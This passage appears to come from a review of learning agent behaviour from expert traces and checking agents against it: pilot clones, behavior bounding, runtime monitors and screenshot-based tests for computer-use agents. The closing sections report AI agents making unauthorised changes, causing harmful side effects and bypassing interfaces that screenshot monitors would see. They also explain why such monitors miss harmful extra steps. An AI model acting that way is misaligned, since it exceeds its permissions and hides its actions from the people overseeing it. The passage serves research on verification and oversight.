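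Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, also produced controllers that were more robust and simpler than earlier ones, by basing the clones on how people continually correct errors. When they compared ways of representing the controllers, trees that could combine several readings in one test were the most robust, while inductive logic programming, which learns rules in a logical language, produced the simplest controllers. A better account of the task therefore improved both robustness and simplicity, but with that account held constant, choosing a representation still meant choosing between the two.

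### Two rules for steering

The clearest case of readability and robustness improving together comes from Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*. An ordinary clone is a direct controller, which computes the action from the state:

Action = f(State)

Their indirect controller first works out what state the pilot would want next, then searches for the action that brings the aircraft closest to it:

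Action = argmin_A diff(model(State, A), Trajectory)

Here the trajectory is a general description, learned from recordings, of where the pilot would want the aircraft to be. The model predicts what each possible action *A* would do, diff measures the gap between that prediction and the trajectory, and argmin picks the action with the smallest gap. The model was simple enough to write in three lines, one each for roll, pitch and airspeed. In the line for roll, moving the stick sideways by one unit changes the roll by about 2.8 degrees after one second.

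Three pilots flew a simulated PC-9, a training aircraft, around a standard left-hand circuit. Eight square windows in the sky, 200 feet wide, marked the route. A learning program called QUIN then looked for qualitative rules, which state only whether one quantity rises or falls with another. From some of the flights, it learned just two rules for steering:

roll = M⁻(a_g)

pitch = M⁻(e_g)

M⁻ means that the quantity on the left falls as the one in brackets rises. The angle a_g is how far left the next window is, and a negative roll is a bank to the left. So the further left the window is, the more the aircraft banks left, and it levels out as it turns towards the window. Similarly, under the second rule, the further the window is above the aircraft's current path, the more the nose goes up.

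A more experienced pilot's recordings gave a slightly different rule for pitch, which also took the flaps into account. With the flaps extended, the nose has to point further down to reach the same window. A reader can see this difference between the expert and the beginner in two lines, but would find it very hard to see in two sets of 28 trees.

These rules alone cannot fly an aircraft because they do not include how much to bank. Šuc and colleagues therefore generated 50 random sets of exact functions consistent with the rules and some common-sense limits, such as zero roll when the window is straight ahead. Of the 50 resulting controllers, 27 completed the circuit at least partially, meaning they flew through five or more windows, missed the others by less than 100 feet and landed successfully.

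The other 23 followed the same rules and failed. A validator who approved the two rules would therefore know that the steering strategy was sensible, but would still have to test a particular controller's numbers in flight to find out whether it would get around the circuit.

The researchers tested ten controllers that had flown the original circuit perfectly on harder versions of the task. All ten completed at least part of the circuit in turbulence, which was absent from the recordings. Eight managed a changed route with a climbing right turn, which no pilot had demonstrated, and a sharper left turn than any in the recordings. Results were similar when the new route was combined with turbulence. Because all ten had already flown the original circuit perfectly, these results do not show how robust a typical controller is.

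A still simpler version used fixed multiples:

roll = −1.8 a_g

pitch = −1.0 e_g + 0.02(flaps − 20)

If the window is 10 degrees to the left, the aircraft banks 18 degrees to the left. This controller also flew both the original and the changed routes and handled turbulence. Changing the multiples to −3 did little harm, because the aircraft keeps measuring the angle to the window and correcting its course.

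The rules could be both short and robust because they refer to the next window rather than to a place on the map. They apply wherever the window is and need no separate branch for each part of the route. The airspeed rule in the same controllers was instead based on distance from the runway. It was a tree with 6 to 10 leaves, and Šuc and colleagues warn that it may not suit other flight plans. Some of the ordinary trees they tried for roll and pitch had up to 20 nodes, were harder to interpret and controlled the aircraft less well.

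This relied heavily on human input. The researchers chose which quantities the rules should describe and supplied the angles to the next window, and they name the need for such expert choices as a limitation. They also judged the readability themselves, which hardly matters for the two rules because they are so short, but matters more for claims about larger trees.

### Keeping a reason with each rule

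In Shiraz and Sammut's 1997 system, Parvaz, a trainer instead builds the autopilot by correcting it. At first the autopilot does nothing, so the aircraft sits on the runway until the trainer pauses the flight and adds a rule to open the throttle. The aircraft then rolls forward but does not take off, so the trainer corrects the autopilot again.

Each correction becomes an exception to an earlier rule. The system shows the trainer the current instrument readings beside those that led to the earlier rule, and the trainer points out the differences that matter. The trainer can also take the controls and fly that part of the flight correctly, and a learning program then writes a rule with at most three tests.

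Everyone who tried it built a working autopilot, including people new to flight simulators. They could describe most of the flight, but some preferred to demonstrate the hard parts, especially the landing. This fits Wallace's view that experts can explain the broad structure of a task better than its details.

Parvaz also partly answers one of Wallace's objections to learned policies, that nobody can explain why a particular part is there. Every rule is stored with the case that led to it, so a validator who doubts a rule can look up the situation in which the autopilot went wrong, though not necessarily what the trainer was thinking.

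### Learning plan operators

All these systems learn how to move the controls. Other researchers wanted rules about the steps people use when they plan, such as "take off" or "fly to the patrol point". A plan operator can describe such a step by listing what must be true before it (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects).

Wang (1995) built OBSERVER, a system that learns operators from experts' solutions to planning problems. Wang tested it on process planning, the task of working out the steps for making a machine part. Someone has to supply the recorded solutions, a vocabulary for describing the domain, and a set of practice problems.

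Suppose an expert picks up a block while the block is on the table, the hand is empty and a lamp is lit. OBSERVER first treats all three facts as preconditions. If the expert later picks up a block with the lamp off, OBSERVER drops the lamp from the list. It finds the effects by comparing the states before and after the step. In this case, the block is no longer on the table and the hand is holding it. OBSERVER then tries to solve practice problems with its operators and corrects them as it goes. In Wang's tests, the learned operators solved problems as effectively as operators written by human experts.

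Process planning is a relatively easy domain to learn in, as van Lent and Laird point out. The recordings contain no noise, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. By contrast, a simulated aircraft keeps moving while the pilot thinks, and dropping a precondition after one exception is risky when that exception may be a mistake.

Van Lent and Laird built their own system, Observo-Soar, for that setting. It learns production rules for an agent program called Soar. These are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the current state. The expert has to announce when they start and finish each goal. When a goal begins, Observo-Soar uses the readings that changed most recently as the conditions for starting that goal. It learns the conditions for stopping in the same way.

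Observo-Soar's developers tested it on a patrol flight in a military simulator. The "expert" was a small version of TacAir-Soar, the program that Wallace later used as a main example. It took off, flew to a point, flew a set distance away from it and came back. Observo-Soar learned nine rules, and its developers judged eight to be reasonable versions of what the expert knew. The ninth, for starting the take-off, included many irrelevant conditions because nearly every reading changes when the simulator starts up. These conditions did no harm because the rule only had to fire once.

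Two of the rules show how much the learned conditions depend on the available features. The readings included features for "heading achieved", "altitude achieved" and "speed achieved", so the rule for ending the take-off tested exactly the three things that mattered. The readings had no such feature for reaching the patrol point. The expert moved on when the distance fell below 3,000 metres, but the reading at that moment was 2,987, so Observo-Soar made 2,987 the condition. On the next flight it added a second exact number. The system could not yet discover the threshold, though a pilot reading the rule would spot the problem at once.

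Its successor, KnoMic (short for Knowledge Mimic), also generalises an expert's recorded behaviour into rules. Van Lent and Laird (1999) say observation especially suits tasks that require realistic, human-like behaviour. Someone still has to mark where the goals change, but KnoMic acquired its knowledge more efficiently than the standard method, in which an engineer elicits knowledge from an expert and programs it.

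### Rules about objects and how they are related

KnoMic represents each situation as a list of readings and their values. *Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming* (Könik and Laird, 2002) explains that this becomes awkward when there are several objects of the same kind, such as three enemies or six doors. Its example is the video game Quake, where a player may have to cross several rooms to fetch an item and a rule to go through door 3 is useless on another map.

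Their learner therefore works with relations between objects. It learned a rule for choosing a door when the player is trying to get an item. The rule amounts to finding the room that contains the item, working out the shortest path there from the current room, and going to the door on that path. It doesn't refer to any particular door or room, so it applies to any map, and someone who has never seen the program can check whether it makes sense.

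This requires extra work from the expert, who has to play the game and also mark each stretch of the recording with the subtask and the objects involved, such as "get item 1" or "go to door 5", by selecting them on a map. The designers also have to supply background knowledge, including how to find a shortest path.

These labels determine which examples the learner uses. To learn when a subtask should end, it compares moments when the expert stopped with moments when the expert carried on. To learn when a subtask should begin, it compares the moments just before the expert chose it with moments when the expert chose something else while pursuing the same larger goal. This keeps the rules short, because the rule for choosing a door does not have to repeat the reasons for wanting the item. A reader has to look for those reasons in the rule for the larger goal.

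The 2002 test covered only the door rule and used randomly generated examples from a simplified model of Quake. Könik and Laird had not yet used recordings of human players or put the learned rules into a Soar agent, so the test showed that the learner could find a sensible rule, but not that an agent could use it to play. They continued the work in *Learning Goal Hierarchies from Structured Observations and Expert Annotations* (2006). Behavior bounding also uses recordings labelled with goals, but its models never have to play the game or fly the aircraft.

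## How can a model be learned only to check another agent's behaviour?

Wallace and John Laird first proposed behavior bounding in 2003 as a way to show where an agent behaves differently from an expert. Wallace described and tested it at greater length in 2009. It was meant to improve on the simpler methods of comparing recordings directly and writing constraints by hand.

### Comparing recordings directly

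Comparing the agent's behaviour directly with the expert's requires no model. A program takes recordings of both doing the same task and removes details that never affect what the expert does. For each of the agent's runs, it finds the most similar expert run and counts the fewest steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make the two match. This count is the edit distance, and each change is a possible error.

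Suppose the expert computes a heading, sets it, contacts the tower and lands. The agent does the same but never contacts the tower. Inserting that step into the agent's run makes the two runs match, so the edit distance is 1 and the report lists the missing call.

Checking an agent against recordings of an expert works less well when a task can be done correctly in many ways. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. An expert would use only a tiny fraction of them, but that could still be far more than anyone could record. A correct run that differs from every recording produces false alarms.

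The variety often comes from a few independent choices. Wallace gives the example of a task with two goals, each of which the expert can achieve in four ways. There are 16 combinations, and direct comparison needs a recording of each. But four recordings are enough to show every way of achieving each goal, if each recording uses a new way for both. With ten such goals, there would be more than a million combinations, and four well-chosen recordings would still be enough. To benefit from this, a program needs a model that treats the goals separately.

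### Writing the constraints by hand

Murphy and Pazzani's system, CLIPS-R, checks and repairs agents written in CLIPS, a language of if-then rules developed at NASA. In *Revision of Production System Rule-Bases* (1994), they relied on a person to state what a correct run must look like. They explain how CLIPS-R works in their paper in Johnson Space Center's *Third Conference on CLIPS Proceedings* (1994).

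The user supplies test cases, each with starting facts and constraints on the outcome and the order of visible actions. CLIPS-R runs the agent on every case and counts the broken constraints. It then picks a group of similar cases with many broken constraints and tries repairs, such as adding a condition to a rule. It keeps the repair that most reduces errors across all cases. If no repair helps, it tries to learn a new rule.

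In one test, the researchers deliberately damaged a 15-rule program for diagnosing car problems. CLIPS-R repaired the program using 50 cases, and the researchers tested the repaired version on the remaining cases. The repairs reduced the average error from 11.2% to 0.7% when the program had one fault, and from 28.0% to 7.2% when it had three.

Another test showed that CLIPS-R can correct every failed case without restoring the original program. Murphy and Pazzani took a program with 93 rules for identifying nematode worms, deleted one rule and damaged another, so that the program got 2 of 50 cases wrong. CLIPS-R corrected both cases, but its new rule did not record an intermediate fact that the deleted rule had recorded, and the repaired rule no longer removed a fact that the original had removed. None of the 50 cases had a constraint that could detect either difference. Murphy and Pazzani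 concluded that CLIPS-R needs a comprehensive library of test cases. They could see what was missing because they had the original rules, which someone checking a new agent would not have.

Hand-written procedures are still useful when someone knows what to require. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks the tool calls of language-model agents, building on methods that businesses use to compare event logs with a prescribed workflow. In one example, an agent that answered questions about code gave the same answer in two runs but looked nothing up in one of them. A rule requiring a lookup would catch this, but only if someone had written it.

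### Building a tree from traces

Behavior bounding learns its constraints from recordings of the expert. The model is a tree with goals at the branching points and actions at the ends. It records which steps belong to each goal, which steps come before others, and the values those steps take, such as an altitude. It marks a goal "And" if the expert always carried out all its steps, and "Or" if the expert sometimes left some out. An "Or" goal can still involve several steps.

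In Wallace's example, a pilot has the goal Fly-Mission and, as part of it, the goal Achieve-Waypoint. The pilot sets the altitude to 30,000, computes the heading to the waypoint, sets that heading, and then moves on to the goal Return-to-Base. The learning program reads this trace once, from beginning to end:

1. When a goal or action first appears under its parent goal, the program adds it to the tree.
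2. The program records its order relative to the other steps of the same goal.
3. When the pilot stops pursuing a goal, the program treats the goal as complete and compares the steps with earlier occurrences of it.
4. If the new occurrence breaks a constraint, the program loosens or removes that constraint.

After one trace, the tree is as strict as it can be. Further traces loosen it:

| New recording of Achieve-Waypoint | What the tree requires afterwards |
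| --- | --- |
| Set-Altitude (30,000), Compute-Heading, Set-Heading | All three steps, in this order, with an altitude of 30,000 |
| Compute-Heading, Set-Altitude (20,000), Set-Heading | All three steps, with Set-Heading last and the others in either order, and an altitude from 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Set-Heading only | No particular step, but the same order and altitude range for any steps that occur |

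The last row shows that the And/Or labels lose detail. The pilot set a heading every time, but the tree would now accept an agent that set its altitude but never a heading. Wallace suggests labelling each step Always or Sometimes instead. Set-Heading would then remain compulsory, and the other two steps would become optional. In preliminary tests on data from a combat game, this brought a minor improvement.

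In behavior bounding, constraints only loosen, so the expert's mistakes can have a lasting effect. If the expert once forgets to set the altitude, the omission counts as acceptable from then on. Sammut and colleagues, by contrast, removed many of their pilots' small slips by pruning the decision trees.

### What the tree leaves out

Like the traces it comes from, the tree leaves out the actor's reasoning. It also has ordering constraints only between steps of the same goal. For example, it can represent the rule that Contact-Tower comes before Land if both are steps of Return-to-Base. If they belong to separate parts of the tree, the program can only record an order between the larger goals that contain them.

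With this restriction, four recordings are enough where sixteen would otherwise be needed, but the tree can also accept combinations the expert would avoid. Suppose a pilot always takes the southern route when flying low and the northern route when flying high, and that choosing the route and choosing the altitude are separate goals. The tree would record both routes and both altitudes but not the connection between them, so it would accept an agent that flew low along the northern route.

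The tree also assumes that the actor pursues only one goal at a time at each level. A pilot can pursue Contact-Tower as part of Return-to-Base, but the tree cannot directly represent a pilot who is returning to base and looking for enemy aircraft at the same time. This limitation caused problems in the combat game.

### How many traces are enough?

Wallace uses a general result from learning theory to estimate how many traces the program needs. Suppose that one of |H| possible trees describes the expert's behaviour exactly, and that the program always chooses a tree consistent with every trace. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen tree is wrong about no more than a fraction ε of future runs, provided that the number of traces, m, satisfies

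m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For a tree with N nodes, where a node is any goal or action, each node needs one bit to record And or Or. It needs at most N more bits to record which nodes it comes before. That is N² + N bits in total, so there are at most 2^(N² + N) possible trees, and the condition becomes

m ≥ (1/ε)((N² + N) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

One of Wallace's test tasks had 32 nodes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is

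m ≥ 10 × (1,056 × 0.693 + 3.00) ≈ 7,350

About 7,350 traces would give at least a 95% chance of a tree that is wrong about no more than 10% of runs. A human pilot is unlikely to record that many flights. But this figure is a worst case, because it allows every node to have an ordering constraint with every other node, while the real tree has constraints only between steps of the same goal. If no goal had more than four steps, each node would need at most 3 ordering bits instead of 32, and about 920 traces would be enough.

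The required number of traces also doesn't depend on how much the expert's behaviour varies. The expert in Wallace's debugging study was a software agent with only four ways of doing its task, so four traces, one of each, would have shown them all. Wallace considers it more important that the required number grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially. The time to process a trace grows with the length of the trace multiplied by the square of the number of nodes.

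The guarantee applies only to future runs from the same mix of situations as the recordings. It also does not cover ranges such as 20,000 to 30,000, because the calculation counts only the And/Or labels and the ordering constraints. Above all, it assumes that some tree of this kind fits the expert's behaviour. If none does, collecting more traces will not make one fit.

### Sorting an agent's behaviour

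To check an agent, the program builds a tree from the agent's traces and compares it with two versions of the expert's tree. The upper boundary is the expert's tree with all its constraints, and the lower boundary keeps only the list of steps that belong to each goal.

Suppose the program has seen the expert carry out Achieve-Waypoint in the two ways that use all three steps. It would sort these agents as follows:

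| What the agent does during Achieve-Waypoint | How this compares with the expert | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always sets the altitude to 25,000, computes the heading and sets it, in that order | Meets every constraint | Likely correct |
| Sometimes sets the heading before computing it | Uses the expert's steps but breaks an ordering constraint | Suspect |
| Contacts the tower | Adds a step that the expert never used for this goal | Known wrong |

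An agent can be stricter than the expert and still pass. For example, the agent in the top row always uses the same order, which is one of the orders the expert used. The program reports each inconsistency it finds as text or in a diagram, so a developer can see which goal to look at.

The recordings cannot always justify labelling behaviour "known wrong". If no recorded flight had a failed radio, an agent that correctly switched to a backup radio could be given this label. Wallace assumes that the recordings are more likely to show every legitimate step than every legitimate order of steps. He also suggests that developers could write the lower boundary by hand while first interviewing the expert, since they often outline the goals at that stage. They might then be able to check the agent's code against the boundary before the agent runs.

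Even the lower boundary rules out most possible sequences. Suppose a tree has four levels of branching and every goal has two parts, giving 15 goals and 16 different actions at the ends. If the actor performs each action once and finishes each goal before starting the next, it can only vary the order of the two parts of each goal, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sequences. Without the tree, the 16 actions could occur in 16! ≈ 2.09 × 10¹³ orders, so the tree accepts only about one order in 6.4 × 10⁸.

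That figure describes random shuffles, but a nearly finished agent is unlikely to perform its actions in a random order. It is more likely to swap two steps of the same goal, for example by landing before contacting the tower. The lower boundary accepts all such swaps, so the ordering constraints in the upper boundary have to catch them.

### Counting errors

To measure how well the method works, Wallace first classifies the ways an agent can depart from the expert's behaviour. In most of the examples, a pilot on patrol sees an enemy aircraft and should ask the command centre for permission before attacking.

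| Error | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The agent leaves out a step | It attacks without contacting anyone |
| Commission | The agent replaces a step with a wrong one | It contacts another pilot instead of the command centre |
| Intrusion | The agent adds a step | It gets permission, but flies on to the next waypoint before returning to attack |
| Misplacement | The agent performs a step at the wrong point | It contacts the control tower after starting to land |
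| Duplication | The agent repeats a step inappropriately | It gets permission and then asks for it again |

Misplacement and duplication are compound errors, which combine several simpler ones. A late call to the tower, for example, is an omission before the landing and an intrusion after it has begun. One error can also cause others. If an agent chooses the wrong goal, every action it takes towards that goal may be wrong, and correcting the goal corrects them all.

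Wallace uses two measures. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a method finds:

Sensitivity = errors found / (errors found + errors missed)

Report density measures how much a person learns from each item in the report:

Report density = errors found / items in the report

Suppose a report has five items. One correctly identifies the late call to the tower, and the other four are false alarms. The correct item counts as three errors found (the misplacement, the omission and the intrusion). If the method also misses three unrelated errors, its sensitivity is 3/6 = 0.5 and its report density is 3/5 = 0.6, even though only one of the five items is correct. Report density therefore favours methods that can report compound errors, and it can make a report look more accurate than it is.

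### Tests in a grid world and a combat game

Wallace tested the method using a correct software agent as the expert, rather than a human, and created faulty agents by randomly changing its rules. Wallace could then compare the agents' rules directly to establish which errors were real. But the tests avoided the difficulties of interviewing a person and recording their goals, which are a large part of the problem the method is meant to solve.

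Wallace then catalogued the errors in the traces by hand. The traces had to include every expected error at least once, because no method based on recordings can find an error that never occurs in them. For comparison, Wallace tested edit distance on the sequence of actions and, separately, on the sequence of goals.

| | Object retrieval | Urban combat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | A grid world with no random events | A 3-D video game with frequent unpredictable events |
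| Nodes in the tree | 32 | 44 |
| Goals and actions per run | About 20 to 30 | 30 to 200 |
| States visited per run | About 65 | About 4,000 |
| Families of experiments | 7 | 6 |

Each family of experiments compared the expert with one faulty agent, using different selections of their traces. In the grid world, behavior bounding produced concise reports and, in six of the seven families, was at least as sensitive as the two edit-distance methods combined.

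The combat game was harder. Another team had built it for other purposes, so it better tests whether the method works on tasks its inventor did not design. Behavior bounding found none of the real errors in two of the six families, because the tree had become too loose. The edit-distance methods had more such failures, and even where they found more errors than behavior bounding, they raised so many false alarms that Wallace doubted their reports would be useful.

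Where behavior bounding found errors, its report density averaged about 0.2. Since one correct item can count as several errors, at most about a fifth of the reported items were correct. A developer would have had to investigate at least about four false alarms for each correct one.

Many of the false alarms came from what Wallace calls floating operators, which are actions that respond to events and do not serve the current goal, such as reloading a weapon while crossing a room. If the expert reloads on some crossings and not on others, the goal of crossing the room becomes an Or goal and all its steps become optional. If the agent reloads on the stairs, where the expert never happened to reload, the program reports the reload as a step that does not belong there.

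Ignoring floating operators raised the average report density from 0.18 to 0.35. These averages exclude the two families in which the method found no real errors, even when it ignored floating operators. Including those families would lower the averages to about 0.12 and 0.23. However, a program that ignores reloading cannot detect when an agent reloads at the wrong time. Wallace suggests that an engineer could label such actions in advance so that the program can treat them separately.

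### When the tree hides a wrong order

In the grid world, edit distance did better than behavior bounding in only one family, which exposed a more basic problem. The expert achieved a goal P either by doing A, then B, then A again, or by doing A and then B. The faulty agent did only B and then A, which the expert never did, and behavior bounding did not detect the error.

The tree missed the error because it has only one node for each step of a goal. In the sequence A, B, A, A comes both before and after B, so the program removes the ordering constraint between them. The tree then accepts A and B in any order. Edit distance on the goals found the error easily because it kept the whole sequence.

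The same problem could hide a serious fault. Suppose an expert pilot always checks the fuel before setting a course, and sometimes checks it again afterwards. An agent that checked the fuel only after setting the course would pass. More recordings of the expert could not restore the missing constraint.

Wallace describes a way round this, in which the developer splits P into two smaller goals. One is A followed by B, which is always necessary, and the other is A alone, which is optional. But someone then has to notice the problem and reorganise the expert's goals to fit the model. The model could instead allow several nodes for the same step. However, if the program added a new node every time a step occurred, the tree would grow with the length of the traces, and the program would need more traces to learn it.

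State machines handle repeated steps differently. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes learning them from recordings of language-model agents. The machines record which step can come directly after which. A machine that also recorded how the expert starts P would reject the sequence B, A, since the expert always starts with A. But it could miss an agent that kept repeating the two steps. For example, it would accept A, B, A, B, A, because each pair of neighbouring steps occurs somewhere in the recordings.

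### Do the reports help people find faults?

A behavior bounding report can save a developer time even if it contains false alarms. To test whether it does, Wallace asked five programmers to correct faulty agents in the grid world. All five belonged to the Soar research group and had at least six months' experience with Soar, the system in which the agents were written. Each corrected one agent using a behavior bounding report and another using their normal tools. Wallace varied the task order and which agent went with which method.

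The expert agent had 78 rules. Each faulty agent differed from it by a single rule:

| | Expert | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the rules | None | One rule added | One rule removed |
| Type of error | None | Intrusion | Commission |
| Different ways of doing the task | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Ways that match the expert's | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average length of a trace | 67 | 69 | 68 |

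Both faulty agents still found the object they were looking for, so checking the result would not have revealed either fault. Watching a single run might have missed the fault too. If each agent used all its methods equally often, a third of Agent A's runs and half of Agent B's would have shown no fault.

After a 15-minute introduction to the reports, the programmers identified the faults significantly faster with a report than without one (p = .0006) and took less time overall (p = .0002). The time they spent changing the rules after identifying a fault did not differ significantly (p = .85). This makes sense because the report shows how the agent's behaviour is wrong, but not which rule to change. In every case, the programmers had corrected the agent when they said they had finished.

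With only five people, a p-value as low as .0006 requires a large and very consistent difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result may not apply to other people or other faults, because the programmers were specialists and Wallace chose faults expected to show the method's strengths. Neither agent had an A, B, A problem, and the grid world had no unpredictable events to produce floating operators. The method was also compared only with ordinary debugging tools, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from the tree. An edit-distance report might have saved time as well.

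Wallace argues that the benefit should be larger on complex tasks, because people using ordinary tools would have to read more and longer traces, while the tree would remain a single diagram. The interface was also an unoptimised first version. The results from the combat game are a reason for caution. Traces there were longer, but the reports had many more false alarms and identified no real errors for two of the agents. A programmer given one of those reports might have found the fault more slowly than without it.

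### Checking an agent while it runs

Testing can cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. *S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) therefore proposes using a similar model to check an agent's decisions as it works. The agent first lists its possible next goals or actions and ranks them. Before the agent chooses one, the checking program ranks the same options by how well they fit the model. The program then combines the two rankings, keeping the agent's preferences wherever they are consistent with the model. For example, if a pilot agent prefers to land but has not contacted the tower, the program can move contacting the tower to the top of the list.

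This requires access to the agent's decision-making. A separate program that only observes the agent's actions is easier to add and can monitor several agents together, but it usually detects a mistake only after the agent has made it. It also cannot detect an error in the agent's goals until it affects an action.

The model's own mistakes matter more when the checking program can change the agent's decisions. A false alarm in a debugging report wastes a developer's time, but here it could prevent a correct action. For example, if an agent's radio had failed and it rightly decided to land without contacting the tower, a false alarm might make it keep trying to call.

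During a run, the state machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* only predict whether the agent is likely to fail, so that a monitor can stop it early. The monitor does not choose a different action for the agent, but a false alarm can still end a run that would have succeeded.

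## How can successful runs of a software agent be turned into a test?

Behavior bounding needs a record of the agent's goals, but agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard often leave only screenshots and a list of clicks and keystrokes. Some recent methods build a test from these recordings alone.

### Why fixed scripts fail

A recorded script requires the same screens in the same order and at the same times. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* gives the example of a test that passes on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday with no change to the code, because a slow network kept a loading screen up for a few extra seconds. The agent waited and finished the task, but the run no longer matched the script. Correct runs can also take different routes, for example by opening a search box from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut.

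*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how often test scripts reject correct work. Two people reviewed an agent's runs that the scripts had marked as failures on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks. One reviewer found 37 runs that had succeeded and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent had typed commands instead of using the windows and menus. Every run the scripts accepted was a real success.

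A test can instead check only a few milestones. In *LlamaTouch* (2024), a testbed for agents that use phone apps, people marked the milestones by hand. For the task of emptying a shopping cart, they marked the text that appears when the cart is empty. This works, but someone has to mark the milestones for every task.

### Building a graph from successful runs

In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu find the milestones automatically from 2 to 10 runs known to be correct. Their program first turns each run into a prefix tree acceptor, a graph in which each node is an observed state, here a screenshot, and each arrow is the action that led to the next state. When the program combines several runs, those that begin the same way share nodes until they diverge.

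To combine the runs, the program has to decide which screenshots show the same state:

1. It compares two screenshots using three measures of visual similarity, such as the share of pixels that differ. If all three clearly indicate a match, it merges the states.
2. If the result is unclear, it asks a language model that accepts images, such as GPT-5.1, whether the differences are meaningful. The prompt explains that a new timestamp is not meaningful, but that different data or a different error message is.
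3. Where the runs differ, the graph branches. Where they reach the same state again, the branches rejoin.

The program then looks for dominators, an idea from compilers. State *d* dominates state *s* if every path from the start to *s* passes through *d*. The program begins at the final state and steps back to its nearest dominator, then to that state's nearest dominator, and so on until it reaches the start. The states it collects on the way are the essential ones.

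### An example with three runs

Suppose an agent has to find a record and save a copy, and a developer has three correct runs:

- Open, Login, Search, Save
- Open, Login, Pop-up, Search, Save
- Open, Login, Search, Error, Search, Save

In the third run, the search fails once and the agent tries again. The merged graph has six states:

| State | States that lead directly to it | Other states on every path to it |
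| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | None | None |
| Login | Open | Open |
| Pop-up | Login | Open, Login |
| Search | Login, Pop-up, Error | Open, Login |
| Error | Search | Open, Login, Search |
| Save | Search | Open, Login, Search |

Pop-up does not dominate Save, because two runs reached Search without it. Error does not dominate Save either, because two runs went straight from Search to Save. The essential states are therefore Open, Login, Search and Save. Keeping the third run's two visits to Search as separate nodes would give the same result, because every path to Save would still pass through the first visit.

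A new run passes if it contains the essential states in this order and ends on a matching screen. Other states can come in between. The program also reports coverage:

coverage = essential states matched / all essential states × 100%

A run that goes Open, Login, Cookie notice, Search, Save has 100% coverage and passes. A run that goes Open, Login, Save has 75% coverage and fails, and the report lists Search as the missing state. The test doesn't measure time, so a run that spent an hour on a loading screen would also pass.

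### Results on 25 test runs

Sharma and colleagues tested the method with an extension they had made for the code editor VS Code. They installed the extension on one virtual machine and left it off another to simulate a bug in the product. They built the model from three correct runs and tested it on 25 others: 11 correct, 11 with the bug, and 3 in which the agent itself made a mistake. The only baseline was the agent's own report of whether it had succeeded.

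| | Agent's own report | Test learned from three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 100% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 100% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 100% |

With no errors in 25 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). The bug was also easy for this method to catch, because a list of required states is well suited to finding omissions. All 11 faulty runs came from the machine without the extension, where the agent could not reach some of the screens that the correct runs had in common. The paper describes no test run in which the agent did everything required and also did something harmful.

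The baseline figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the breakdown, the agent wrongly reported one success and one failure. Two mistakes in 25 runs would give an accuracy of 92%. A figure of 82.2% is impossible with 25 runs, since each run counts for 4 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The program was less successful at explaining failures. It attributed 8 of the 11 product bugs to the product, but only 1 of the 3 agent mistakes to the agent. A developer would still have to investigate most failures to find out whether the product or the agent was at fault.

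### When the sample runs are misleading

If all the sample runs share a step, the test requires that step, even if it is optional. Had the pop-up appeared in all three runs above, it would have dominated Save, and any later run without it would have failed. Suppose an optional screen appears in 90% of correct runs. The chance that all three sample runs contain it is 0.9³, or about 73%, and with ten sample runs the chance is still about 35%. When all the sample runs contain the screen, the test rejects the 10% of correct runs that lack it.

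Steps that can happen in either order cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent has to change a privacy setting and a backup setting in separate windows before saving. One sample run opens the privacy window first, and the other opens the backup window first. In the merged graph, one path goes from the privacy window straight to Save, and another from the backup window straight to Save. Neither window is on every path, so neither counts as essential, even though both runs opened both windows. An agent that opened neither could pass if the last screen looked the same. Wallace's goal tree would keep both steps without fixing their order.

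A single flawed sample run can also remove a necessary step from the test. If an agent once skipped the search and happened to save the right record, Search would no longer dominate Save. In *Beyond Task Completion*, about 27% of GPT-5's successes involved unsound procedure. At that rate, three successes chosen at random would include at least one unsound run about 61% of the time.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with coding agents. It classified 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix through a poor process, such as repeated trial and error. Of the 47 tasks, 30 had at least one Lucky Pass.

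Someone therefore has to review how the sample runs reached their results, which is harder than checking the results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic verifiers agreed with people less often about an agent's process than about its outcome, and attributes the difference to process being more subjective.

### Does the test detect an extra harmful action?

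Extra states in a run do not generally make it fail the test. In the paper's example, the model requires A, B, C and D, and a run that goes A, X, B, Y, Z, C, D passes, whatever X, Y and Z are. GitHub describes such extra states as "incidental noise".

In the earlier example, an agent that deleted a customer's record between Search and Save would pass unless the deletion changed a required screen so much that the screen no longer matched. Deleting a file in an unrelated folder would probably not change a required screen that much.

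Wallace's goal tree would report the deletion as an intrusion, but it also raises many false alarms. The dominator test avoids these by ignoring extra steps. Neither method can distinguish a harmful extra step from a harmless one, because successful runs do not show what is forbidden. *Automata from Agent Traces* cites E. Mark Gold's more general 1967 proof that positive examples alone are not enough to identify the underlying rules.

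Harmful extra actions are common enough to matter. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models attempted 201 office tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also found harmful side effects in runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of tasks, these agents bypassed the visible interface, so screenshots might not show what they did.

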